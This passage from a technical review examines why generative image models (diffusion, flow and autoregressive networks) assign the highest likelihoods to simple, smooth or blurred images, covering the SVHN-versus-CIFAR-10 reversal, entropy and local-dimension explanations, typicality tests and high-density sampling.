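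Guth and colleagues also changed the pixels of ten images in small steps, each chosen to raise the density. The images generally became smoother, with some visual artefacts. For one photograph close to the average, the density rose from 12.4 to 20.6 decibels per dimension. It didn't rise for photographs that started above about 21, which Guth and colleagues put down to numerical instability. Steps chosen to lower the density added noise and, in the plainest images, regular geometric patterns.

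Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, removed detail more directly by blurring images. They used an existing diffusion model trained on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, at 256 × 256 pixels in colour. Each image has 196,608 numbers, 64 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. They blurred 192 test portraits at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood above that of the sharp originals, and stronger blurring raised it more.

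Comparing blurred and sharp versions of the same portrait gives better evidence than ranking different photographs, because the face, pose and light stay the same. But the most heavily blurred portraits are little more than soft patches of colour, unlike anything in the training set. Their scores show how the model extrapolates, as do the scores a CIFAR-10 model gives to digits.

Karczewski and colleagues then compared the likelihoods with the size of each image as a PNG file and found that images with smaller files tended to have higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. They calculated this from 1,344 images, but these were the same 192 portraits, each included unblurred and at six levels of blur.

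Blurring an image both shrinks its file and raises its likelihood, so blur alone could produce most of this correlation. If the level of blur accounted for 95% of the variation in both quantities, and the remaining differences between faces were unrelated, the correlation over all 1,344 images would still be 95%. The 97% correlation therefore shows that file size tracks likelihood over a very wide range of sharpness, but it is much weaker evidence that file size predicts how ordinary, sharp portraits rank by likelihood. Karczewski and colleagues attribute the link to local dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change and still be plausible.

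The same pattern holds for images that haven't been blurred. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) reports that, among typical samples from flow models, those with higher density tend to be smooth, while those with lower density tend to be rich in detail. Zilberstein and colleagues also cut the centre out of a celebrity portrait and used three different methods to fill the hole, several times each. The completed pictures shared the same surroundings, and those with smoother centres generally had higher densities.

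### Do separately trained models agree?

An estimate could depend heavily on which photographs were in the training set. Guth and colleagues tested for this by dividing the ImageNet training images into two separate halves. They trained one energy model on images from each half and compared the two models' scores for the same photographs. They repeated this with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training images per model.

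With few training images, the two models gave the same photograph very different scores. The gap narrowed as the training sets grew, and at 100,000 images each the scores were almost identical. Plain photographs needed more data than textured ones before the models agreed about them. Guth and colleagues estimated the remaining disagreement at roughly 0.1 decibels per dimension. For a greyscale image, that is still a factor of about 10⁴¹ in probability density, but tiny compared with the 34.4 decibels that separate the plainest photographs from the most textured.

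The error in an estimate can come from variance, which is how much the estimate would change with a different sample of data, or from bias, which is the error that remains whichever sample is used. Agreement between the halves shows that the variance is small, but it doesn't rule out bias, because the two models had the same design and training method and could share the same mistake.

Guth and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that it is probably small because the model's average score on test photographs is good. That is reasonable for ordinary photographs, since an average error of a few tenths of a bit per dimension is small compared with the differences between plain and textured images. The argument is weaker at the extremes. If the model overrated the plainest 1% of photographs by 5 bits per dimension, the average would change by only 0.05 bits.

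The average also includes no grey squares or random pixels. Guth and colleagues warn that training does not control the energy away from real photographs, so the model may be unreliable at detecting out-of-distribution images. They have no proof that a low training error guarantees an accurate density, and the total probability may not be exactly 1.

The method of calculating likelihood is another possible source of error. Karczewski and colleagues checked it on two diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, one for high likelihood and the other for good-looking samples. They generated 512 images and compared the usual likelihood, calculated along a smooth path from image to noise, with an estimate that takes less computation and that they recorded while generating each image. The two estimates had correlations of 0.996 and 0.999. The choice of calculation can therefore shift the scores of generated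 images without changing their order much. Both calculations use the same denoising network, so the comparison doesn't test for errors in it.

Models with different designs provide a stronger check. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several networks and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of rankings. Their diffusion model is the ImageNet network that Guth and colleagues released, so it adds no new training run to the evidence. Lu and colleagues had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images to fit it, whereas the autoregressive PixelCNN++ was trained on CIFAR-10 at its original size. Despite these differences, the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.89. Each had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking from iGPT, another autoregressive model.

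Lu and colleagues also included I-JEPA, which learns to describe the hidden parts of a photograph from the visible parts and doesn't generate images. To score an image, they measured how much the network stretches volume around it and combined this with a bell curve for the network's outputs. The score may not be a true density, since nothing ensures that it adds up to 1. Its ranking of images had a correlation of 0.46 with the diffusion model's and 0.49 with iGPT's.

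Lu and colleagues tested whether the shared order reflects simplicity by comparing each ranking with two measures, JPEG file size and the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Lower values of both indicate a simpler image.

| Model | Correlation with small JPEG size | Correlation with small differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
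| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

All eight correlations are positive, but Lu and colleagues overstate the agreement when they say that the measures recover essentially the same ranking. The density under PixelCNN++ tracks file size far more closely than it tracks differences between neighbouring pixels, so the two measures of simplicity rank many images differently. File size is the better guide to density for both PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model. That makes sense, because JPEG also saves space on regular patterns, which score as complex on a measure of local differences.

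The pattern extends to rectified flow, a newer kind of model that learns to turn noise into images along nearly straight paths. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms that the likelihoods these models assign to held-out images also depend heavily on complexity. Agreement across so many designs makes it unlikely that the order comes from a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show that the order is correct. The models could agree because they all match the true density, or because neural networks in general tend to overrate simple images.

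One network, DINOv2, broke the pattern on CIFAR-10. It learns general-purpose image features and was scored in the same way as I-JEPA. Its ranking had almost no correlation with those of the diffusion model (−0.05), PixelCNN++ (−0.07) and iGPT (−0.02). Only I-JEPA's ranking resembled it, with a correlation of 0.42. Lu and colleagues suspect that enlarging the images caused the mismatch, since DINOv2 had learned from photographs of much higher resolution than CIFAR-10's.

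The exception disappeared on ImageNet photographs of eagles, where DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model all ranked clean, simple pictures above cluttered ones. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.57 and with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66. This fits the suspicion that enlargement caused the exception, but the comparison covers only eagles and changes the photographs as well as their resolution. I-JEPA also received enlarged CIFAR-10 images and still favoured simple ones, so enlargement can't be the whole explanation. Shrinking the eagle photographs to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging them again would test its effect directly.

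## Would a perfect model also favour simple images?

Networks with different designs assign high densities to simple images, but they might all be wrong in the same way. An artificial collection of images avoids this problem because its true density has an exact formula, so no network has to estimate it.

### Complex images spread over more volume

Suppose a collection consists of colour images the size of CIFAR-10's, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Half of the images are plain, with each of the 3,072 values differing from mid-grey by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. The other half are rough, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A perfect model of this collection would compute its exact density.

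At a distance s from its centre, a bell curve in d dimensions with standard deviation σ has the density:

(2πσ²)^(−d/2) · e^(−s²/(2σ²))

Nearly all images of either kind lie about σ√d from mid-grey, so the exponent is about −d/2 for both and only the first factor differs. A typical plain image therefore has a higher density than a typical rough one by a factor of (0.1/0.01)³⁰⁷², or 10³⁰⁷².

Plain and rough images are equally common, so frequency doesn't explain the difference in density. Rough images vary ten times as far in each of 3,072 directions, so the same probability mass is spread over 10³⁰⁷² times the volume. Converting density to bits in the usual way gives about 3.4 bits per dimension for a plain image and 6.7 for a rough one, or file sizes of roughly 1,300 and 2,600 bytes.

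Frequency hardly matters even when it is very unequal. If only one image in a million were plain, the factor would still be about 10³⁰⁶⁶. Guth and colleagues give the general rule. Suppose a group of images makes up a fraction f of a collection and spreads evenly over a region of volume V. Its density is f/V, and V grows like rᵈ, where r is the width of the region, so:

−log density = d · log r − log f

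With thousands of dimensions, the volume term is much larger than the frequency term. An image's density therefore depends mostly on how much volume its kind of image takes up, and hardly at all on how often that kind occurs. The paper's own estimates, uncertain by about 0.1 decibels per dimension, are far too coarse to recover the frequencies.

Photographs plausibly work the same way. If you move the pebbles in a photograph of gravel, or change their shades, you get another plausible photograph of gravel. Far fewer changes to a photograph of a blank wall would leave it still showing a blank wall.

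The argument needs plain photographs to make up at least a tiny share of the collection. *Why are images smooth?* (Feige, 2014) gives a reason to expect this whatever the world looks like. In Feige's model, an environment is a huge grid of cells with any pattern, and each image shows part of it at one of k zoom levels, with every pixel averaging the cells it covers. Feige proved that the squared difference between neighbouring pixels, averaged over all such images, can't exceed 1/k. For example, a giant checkerboard looks uniformly grey from far away, and from very close nearly all neighbouring pixels fall in the same square, so it looks rough only at the zoom levels in between.

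With 20 zoom levels, enough to go from an insect to a landscape, the bound is 0.05, compared with an average of 0.167 for random pixels. The bound is fairly weak, and photographers don't choose zoom levels at random, but it implies that pictures taken at many scales will normally be smooth.

### When a simpler dataset comes out ahead

The mixture shows how a perfect model can assign the highest likelihood to the plain images in the dataset it has learned. Images of house numbers come from a different dataset than CIFAR-10's photographs, so their likelihood also depends on how well the model fits them.

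As before, let p be the distribution that the model learned from and q the model. Let r be the distribution of another dataset. For any image x from that dataset:

log q(x) = log r(x) − log [r(x)/q(x)]

Averaged over images from r, the first term is minus the entropy of r, and the second is minus the divergence of r from the model:

average log-likelihood on r = −H(r) − KL(r ‖ q)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this identity to explain the reversal. H(r) can differ enormously from one dataset to another. For a perfect model, q equals p, so the other dataset gets the higher average likelihood whenever:

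KL(r ‖ p) < H(p) − H(r)

The left side is how many extra bits the model needs because the images are unfamiliar, and the right side is how many fewer it needs because they are simpler. Glow's scores give rough estimates of both for house numbers (SVHN). The CIFAR-10 model needs about 0.33 more bits per dimension for them than a Glow trained on SVHN. It still needs 1.08 fewer for them than for its own test photographs, so the reduction from simplicity must be about 1.41. These figures treat Glow's scores as entropies, but the scores are only upper bounds. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem inferred that SVHN's entropy is lower from how much simpler its images are, and didn't measure the entropies either.

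The penalty can also exceed the saving. Suppose a model has perfectly learned only the rough images from the mixture above and then scores plain ones. The saving is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits per dimension. If the plain images vary around a shade that differs from mid-grey by m, the penalty is 2.61 + 72.1m² bits per dimension. With m = 0, the plain images score higher than the rough ones by 0.71 bits per dimension, or about 2,200 bits per image, even though the training source would practically never produce one. With m = 0.15, the penalty is 4.23 bits per dimension and the plain images score lower. The penalty equals the saving when m is just under 0.1.

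A bell curve has some density everywhere, so this example may give unfamiliar images more density than the true distribution does. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers no probability at all, KL(r ‖ p) is infinite and a perfect model ranks them last, however simple they are. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this, and because real models rank house numbers highly, they accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation.

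I would expect this objection to be decisive if it weren't so fragile.

Suppose a model puts one millionth of its probability mass on house numbers, distributed just as in SVHN. Then q(x) is at least r(x)/1,000,000 for every house number, so the divergence can't exceed log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits per image. This lowers the log-likelihood of each CIFAR-10 photograph by about 0.0000014 bits, a difference no test set could detect. So a perfect model favours house numbers if CIFAR-10's source contains even a trace of such images and gives them zero probability if it contains none, and we can't tell which is true from 50,000 photographs.

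The identity is also only about averages. In a later addition to their paper, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to say something about individual images. The chance that a random image from the simpler dataset scores higher than a random one from the other is at least:

1 − (sum of the two variances of the log-likelihood) / (difference in average log-likelihood)²

For the plain and rough images, this bound guarantees more than 99.99%. For photographs it may guarantee nothing, because their scores vary so much. The scores of ImageNet photographs have a standard deviation of about 1.36 bits per dimension, more than the 1.08 gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If CIFAR-10's scores vary as widely, the bound falls below zero. The AUROC of 6.4% is therefore a finding about these datasets, consistent with the identity but not implied by it.

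### Counting the ways an image can vary

In the mixture, plain and rough images differ in how far they vary. Photographs can also differ in local dimension, the number of directions in which they can vary. Guth and colleagues measure it by adding noise of variance t to an image x and running the best possible denoiser on the result:

local dimension = average of ‖x − denoised image‖² / t

Suppose the plausible images around x form a flat sheet with k directions. The denoiser can remove noise that points away from the sheet, but noise along the sheet looks like real variation between images, so it stays. The remaining squared error is about k × t, so the formula gives k.

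The density follows from these measurements. Let D(x, σ) be the local dimension of x when the noise has standard deviation σ. A formula that Guth and colleagues quote is equivalent to:

log₁₀ density of x = constant + ∫ (d − D(x, σ)) d(log₁₀ σ)

Each direction in which an image can't vary multiplies its density by ten for every tenfold range of noise over which this holds. We can check this on the mixture. At noise levels between 0.01 and 0.1, plain images can vary in few of the 3,072 directions and rough images in most of them. The difference, summed over all noise levels, is exactly one tenfold range in every direction, so the plain images are again 10³⁰⁷² times as dense.

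Guth and colleagues found that the local dimension of greyscale ImageNet photographs with 4,096 pixels depends heavily on both the photograph and the noise. Across noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², the dimensions span almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. Plain photographs have few free directions even when the noise is quite faint, while heavily textured ones have nearly all 4,096 even when it is fairly strong. This is hard to reconcile with simple versions of the manifold hypothesis, the common assumption that photographs lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels. The dimension estimates aren't independent evidence for the density ranking, though, because both come from the same network.

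*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) also estimates local dimension, using the slopes of a diffusion model's log-density. Close to a surface of plausible images, these slopes point almost straight back towards it. The method adds faint noise to one image many times, collects the slopes, and counts how many independent directions they cover. The remaining directions run along the surface, and their number is the estimated dimension. For spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions inside a 100-dimensional space, the estimates were 11 and 51.

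For handwritten digits, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-model estimates of 66 dimensions for a 1 and 152 for a 9. The lower estimate for 1s fits their high density in the rankings of Krusinga and colleagues.

*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) compared local dimension with PNG file size and found a rank correlation between 0.82 and 0.88 on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Images that compress well seem to have fewer ways to vary.

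The actual counts are much less trustworthy. Kamkari and colleagues found that theirs depended strongly on the design of the network, and Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, point out that the original proof of the method covered only flat surfaces. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, tested the estimators on artificial data in 3,072 dimensions. On a curved surface with 900 dimensions, the method of Kamkari and colleagues was off by 783 on average and that of Stanczuk and colleagues by 2,171. Osada's own method, which counts only the directions in which the log-density is nearly flat, was off by 19. The order of the estimates may be more reliable than their size, since in Kamkari and colleagues' own tests on artificial data, their method always ranked the surfaces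 correctly.

### High density on a thin region

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) uses local dimension to explain why the reversal happens in only one direction. Its example is a three-dimensional model with two clusters far apart, a thin sheet representing the training data and a thin line representing simpler data from elsewhere. If both are 1 unit across and 0.0001 units thick, and the line has only a thousandth of the probability mass, the line's probability density is still about ten times the sheet's, because the line is thin in two directions and the sheet in only one.

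A model can therefore give simple images a very high density while assigning them almost no probability mass. It can't do the same for images more complex than its training data, because they fill a larger volume. A high density there would add up to a large mass, which the model would have to take away from the training images. This matches the results for Glow, which gives SVHN images higher densities than CIFAR-10 images whichever of the two datasets it was trained on. Kamkari and colleagues also estimated local dimensions for a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST. The flow gave digits higher densities than clothes, and the digits had lower local dimensions.

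Kamkari and colleagues disagree with Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem about what a perfect model would do. They find it "extremely plausible" that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common, whereas the entropy argument requires the two datasets to overlap. If so, the true density at an image of a house number is about zero, and the model's high value there is a mistake. Training barely penalises this mistake, as with the model that puts a millionth of its probability mass on house numbers.

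This seems the better account of the reversal between datasets, but it doesn't explain why the extra density falls on house numbers in particular. The mistake takes little probability mass, but so would the same mistake in countless other thin regions. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that the design of the networks directs the density towards house numbers.

### Does low pixel variance explain the reversal?

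Nalisnick and colleagues had already offered a more specific reason to expect high likelihoods for SVHN. They approximated the log-likelihood around the average image x₀ by a quadratic curve, with a slope and a curvature. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average image, so the slope drops out of the comparison:

average log q on SVHN − average log q on CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

H is the matrix of second derivatives of log q at x₀. Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which gives how much each pixel value varies and how each pair of values varies together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction, as it does at a peak, a dataset that varies less in every direction has the higher average log-likelihood.

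Nalisnick and colleagues then worked this out for a version of Glow that changes volume by the same factor for every image. The difference becomes:

(12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / (2v)

Here v is the variance of the noise distribution that the flow maps images to, and the three a's depend on the network's weights. The other numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. In the first channel, CIFAR-10's variance is 61.9 and SVHN's is 49.6. Squares can't be negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as the plain images sit inside the rough ones when both vary around the same grey.

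Their experiments agreed. When they trained this version of Glow, SVHN did get the higher likelihood. Fading images towards grey, which shrinks their variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets. Guth and colleagues found the same effect when they lowered the contrast of single photographs.

Lu and colleagues tested the explanation by adding faint random noise to SVHN's house-number images and scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The ranking reversed, with the noisy images scoring lower than the CIFAR-10 photographs. But the noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

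The paper gives the variance of the noise as σ² = 0.0064, but that would have raised the pixel variance to about 0.0566. The reported change instead fits a standard deviation of σ = 0.0064, which is only 1.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale and gives a variance of about 0.00004.

Lu and colleagues conclude that differences in variance can't explain the reversal and that a quadratic approximation is far too coarse for real images. The test refutes the version of the formula that uses each pixel's variance separately, at least for an ordinary Glow, which changes volume by different factors for different images. It doesn't refute the general formula, because that also accounts for how pixels vary together.

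Suppose the model's density were a bell curve with a full covariance matrix Σ. The curvature H would be −Σ⁻¹, and adding independent noise of variance σ² to every pixel value would lower the average log-likelihood by:

(σ²/2) · Tr(Σ⁻¹)

Tr(Σ⁻¹) is the sum of 1/variance over all the independent directions in which images vary. The directions with the least variance contribute the most to this sum, and in photographs those directions carry fine detail.

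The effect appears with just two neighbouring pixels. Suppose each has a variance of 0.05 and their correlation is 0.999, so they nearly always match. Their sum varies a lot, but the variance along the direction in which they differ is only 0.00005. Adding noise with a variance of 0.00004 barely changes the variance of each pixel but nearly doubles the variance in that direction. By the formula, this noise lowers the log-density by 0.59 bits for the pair, or about 900 bits for an image with 3,072 values. If the pixels had the same variance but were uncorrelated, the drop for the whole image would be about 2 bits.

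In the experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues, images of house numbers scored 3,302 bits higher per image. To cancel that lead, 1/variance would have to average about 36,000, a standard deviation of 0.005, or 1.3 steps in pixel value. Fine detail in smooth photographs could well vary that little, but we would have to measure the model's curvature to know.

The result also fits the entropy identity. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 makes the house numbers much more complex, even though they look unchanged to a person. The noise alone has an entropy of 2.76 bits per dimension, and adding it to an unrelated image can't give a lower total. Even a perfect model trained on noisy house numbers would therefore need at least 2.76 bits per dimension to encode them, while the CIFAR-10 Glow needed 2.389 for the clean ones. The divergence probably grows as well, since few CIFAR-10 photographs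 contain noise of this kind.

### Densities too high for the pixel grid

The volume argument treats pixel values as continuous, but image files store them in 256 steps, which matters for the highest densities. The conversion to bits breaks down above 24.1 decibels per dimension. Beyond that point, the density can't be constant within one step of pixel value, because the image's probability would exceed 1. The plainest photographs score up to 37.0, so their density must peak sharply within the step.

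These peaks probably come from exactly repeated values. In a blank white background, thousands of neighbouring pixels may all have the value 255. On a continuous scale, the difference between two such pixels is exactly zero, and a model trained with finer noise can give that match a higher density. The real scene was surely less uniform, but rounding and overexposure removed the small differences, so the model gives the photograph a higher density.

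This can also inflate scores below 24.1. Suppose 30% of a photograph is pure white and the model gives that part 37 decibels per dimension, when whole-number storage justifies at most 24.1. The excess raises the whole photograph's score by almost 4 decibels per dimension, which is close to one standard deviation of the ImageNet scores.

Local dimension has the same problem. Guth and colleagues note that the steps between pixel values prevent it from being resolved at noise variances below about 10⁻⁵, so the low dimensions of plain photographs below that level may partly reflect rounding.

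The uniform grey square's density, 47.5 decibels per dimension, is too high for even narrow peaks to explain. Once noise with a variance of 10⁻⁹, the faintest used in training, is added to the images, no distribution of them can have a density above 41.0 decibels per dimension. The grey square's score therefore depends on how the network extrapolates to noise levels it never trained on.

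## Why do models almost never generate the images they rate most probable?

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that a model trained on Fashion-MNIST never generated an entirely black image, even though that image had the highest density of any that researchers tried. They explain this with the typical set, the region that holds nearly all of a distribution's probability mass. In many dimensions, this region may not include the densest points, as is the case for a bell curve.

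### A bell curve with an empty centre

Suppose a model draws each of an image's 3,072 values independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at distance s from the centre, where every value is 0, is proportional to e^(−s²/2), so it is highest at the centre. If 0 stands for mid-grey, the image with the highest density is a uniform grey square.

The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of its 3,072 squared values. Each squared value averages 1, so the sum averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Nearly every sample's distance from the centre is therefore within 2 units of √3,072, or 55.4. At that distance, the log-density is lower than at the centre by 55.4²/2 = 1,536 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.72 bits per dimension, which makes the centre about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as dense.

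Samples almost never land near the centre because that region has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance s from the centre grows like s³⁰⁷¹. This volume grows faster than density falls until a distance of about 55.4, where the shell's probability mass, the product of volume and density, peaks sharply. The chance that a sample lands within half that distance, 27.7 units, is below 1 in 10⁴²⁴.

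The same thing happens with ordinary probabilities, so it also applies to models that predict whole-number pixel values. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 3,072 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 10²¹⁶ times as probable as any particular sequence with the usual 60% heads, but there are so many of those sequences that all heads practically never comes up.

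The formal definition goes back to Shannon. A sequence of N images belongs to the typical set if its average negative log-density is within a small margin ε of the entropy H:

H − ε ≤ −[log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)] / N ≤ H + ε

By the law of large numbers, nearly all long sequences of independent images satisfy this. A single image is a sequence of length 1, so the law doesn't apply to it directly. The reasoning still works for a single image drawn from the bell curve, because its 3,072 independent values act like a long sequence. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so it may fail there.

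### Typicality as an explanation for the reversal

Choi and colleagues suggested typicality as a possible explanation for the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images in 2018, and Nalisnick and colleagues made it their main explanation a year later. Under this explanation, house numbers lie in a region where a CIFAR-10 model assigns high density but almost no total probability, like the centre of a high-dimensional bell curve. As evidence, Nalisnick and colleagues note that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number. That is consistent with typicality, but it would also be true if the high density were a small error in a thin region. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the high likelihoods to model error instead.

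Glow allows a more direct check because it maps each image to a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, where the points should follow a standard normal distribution. If Glow fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, the photographs would map to points about 55.4 units from the centre. Choi and colleagues found average distances between 42 and 54 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, so even the CIFAR-10 photographs fall outside the typical set.

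Choi and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar images by how far each image landed from the sphere of radius 55.4. Against SVHN, this distance test had an AUROC of 74.4%, compared with 7.5% for likelihood. But it had only 22.9% against CelebA portraits and 12.3% against shrunken ImageNet photographs, where likelihood had reached 75.6% and 93.8%. They concluded that it was premature to treat typicality as the only reason for the reversal.

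Later results have weakened their other argument. Their method of subtracting the variance across five models shouldn't help if the problem is typicality, because in a bell curve the resulting score is still highest at the centre. But Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce the method's success, and Bomatter and colleagues got an AUROC of only 33.2% when they tried it with a modern flow. The distances are still hard for the typicality account to explain, but they cover only the noise side of Glow. An image's density also depends on the Jacobian term, and Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that a test based on the full likelihood can use this extra information.

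### Testing for a typical density

Their test flags images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as images whose likelihood is unusually low. It has three steps:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images, as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Draw many random batches of M images from held-out data of the same kind, and record how far each batch's average lies from the entropy. The distance that 99% of the batches stay within becomes the threshold.
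3. Flag a new batch of M images if its average lies further from the entropy than the threshold.

The table gives the percentage of batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces.

| Model | Trained on | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
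| Glow | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN | Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because averaging the scores of M images divides their spread by √M, which makes a difference between two datasets' averages stand out. If the averages are the same, no batch size helps. PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters overlapped almost perfectly with those for clothes. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average for CIFAR-10 photographs was even closer to the entropy estimate than the average for CelebA's test portraits, so no threshold could have flagged the photographs without also flagging the portraits.

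The test has this weakness even when the model is perfect. In the earlier example, the rough images have values that vary around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a perfect model's samples lie about 0.1 × √3,072 from mid-grey. A uniform square that is 0.1 lighter than mid-grey lies at exactly that distance, so its density is typical. The test would pass any number of such squares, although the model would practically never generate one.

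Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe the general problem in terms of entropy. The test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data. Incoming images can be both unfamiliar and simpler than the training images, and the two effects on the likelihood can cancel.

Often there is only one image to judge, and then the test is much less reliable. Bomatter and colleagues measured its AUROC on single images in 2026:

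| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% |

The test largely corrects the reversal on SVHN but makes the other results slightly worse. CelebA portraits have likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10 photographs but less spread out, so a portrait's likelihood tends to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than a CIFAR-10 photograph's is. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images the test rated most foreign in the comparison with SVHN were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

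### Steering a diffusion model towards dense images

Karczewski and colleagues built a procedure for seeing the densest images of a diffusion model, which ordinary sampling almost never generates. It starts with pure noise and removes part of it in the ordinary way, down to a chosen noise level. It then follows a deterministic path from this partly denoised image to a clean one.

The path differs from ordinary sampling in how far the image moves at each step. In the simplest setting, the noise variance falls by a small amount Δt per step, and the network estimates the image slope, the direction in which the negative log-density rises fastest. There are then three ways to take the step:

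- The ordinary random sampler moves the image against the slope by Δt times the slope, then adds a little fresh noise.
- The ordinary deterministic sampler moves it half as far and adds no noise.
- The high-density sampler moves it the full distance and adds no noise.

Without the fresh noise, nothing offsets the stronger pull towards dense regions. Suppose clean values follow a standard normal distribution, the noise has variance 3, and a noisy value is 4. The ordinary deterministic path ends at 2, while the high-density path ends at 1, the most probable clean value given that noisy value.

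With 3,072 such values, a noisy image starts about 111 units from the centre. The ordinary path takes it to 55.4 units, the typical distance for a sample, and the high-density path takes it to 27.7, where samples almost never fall. The high-density path ends even closer to the centre if it starts from more noise.

For a bell curve, the high-density path leads to the densest clean image given the noisy one (the mode), with a tiny error from the noise left at the last step. Karczewski and colleagues derived an equation for following the mode in other distributions. It has an extra term that depends on how the curvature of the log-density changes from place to place. This term is zero for a bell curve because the curve's logarithm is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere.

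For photographs the term isn't zero, but computing it would make each step require at least 6,000 times as much computation on CIFAR-10 and about 400,000 times as much on 256 × 256 images. The sampler therefore leaves it out, so it is no longer guaranteed to reach the mode. Even the full equation works only if the mode moves smoothly as the noise decreases. Karczewski and colleagues found that the mode can jump from one peak to another in a mixture of three bell curves.

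The approximation still finds very dense images. In a test on CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared the high-density result with 512 ordinary random samples that started from the same noisy image. None of the 512 had a higher density given that starting image, at any noise level they tried. Zero out of 512 shows only that denser samples make up less than about 0.6% of the total, but the gap in likelihood suggests that they are much rarer. These are the averages in bits per dimension, where lower means denser, over the range of starting noise levels:

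| Model | Ordinary images | High-density images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 2.65 to 0.24 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.10 to −2.74 |
| Portraits at 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −2.58 to −4.01 |
| Churches at 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −0.66 to −1.15 |

The negative scores again come from densities that peak sharply within one step of pixel value. The CIFAR-10 scores are all positive, but the gap is still as large as 3.9 bits per dimension, or eight standard deviations of the ordinary scores.

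The appearance of the dense images depends on the noise level at which the path begins. High noise gives blank images, moderate noise gives cartoon drawings with clean outlines and flat colours, and low noise gives blurry pictures. None of the training sets contained cartoons. A cartoon keeps the main shapes of a photograph but drops the texture, which removes most of the ways the image could vary.

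The scores of these images may be unreliable, because the path leaves the region where the network was trained. In the bell-curve example, when the noise variance has fallen to 1, ordinary noisy images lie about 78 units from the centre, but the path passes 55 units from it. The network is then estimating slopes for images unlike any it was trained on at that noise level. The cartoons could show where the true density is high, or only how the network extrapolates.

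### Photographs have no single typical density

The scores of samples from the bell curve have a standard deviation of only 0.018 bits per dimension. The centre scores 0.72 bits above the average, which is 39 standard deviations. Among ImageNet photographs, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 1.36 bits, the same gap would be only about half a standard deviation. The scores of the ordinary generated CIFAR-10 samples in the table above also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.49 bits, more than 25 times that of the bell curve.

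Guth and colleagues call this wide spread of scores a lack of concentration. When samples come from a bell curve, differences between individual pixels average out and the scores stay close together. This fails for photographs because a plain scene makes thousands of pixels predictable at once.

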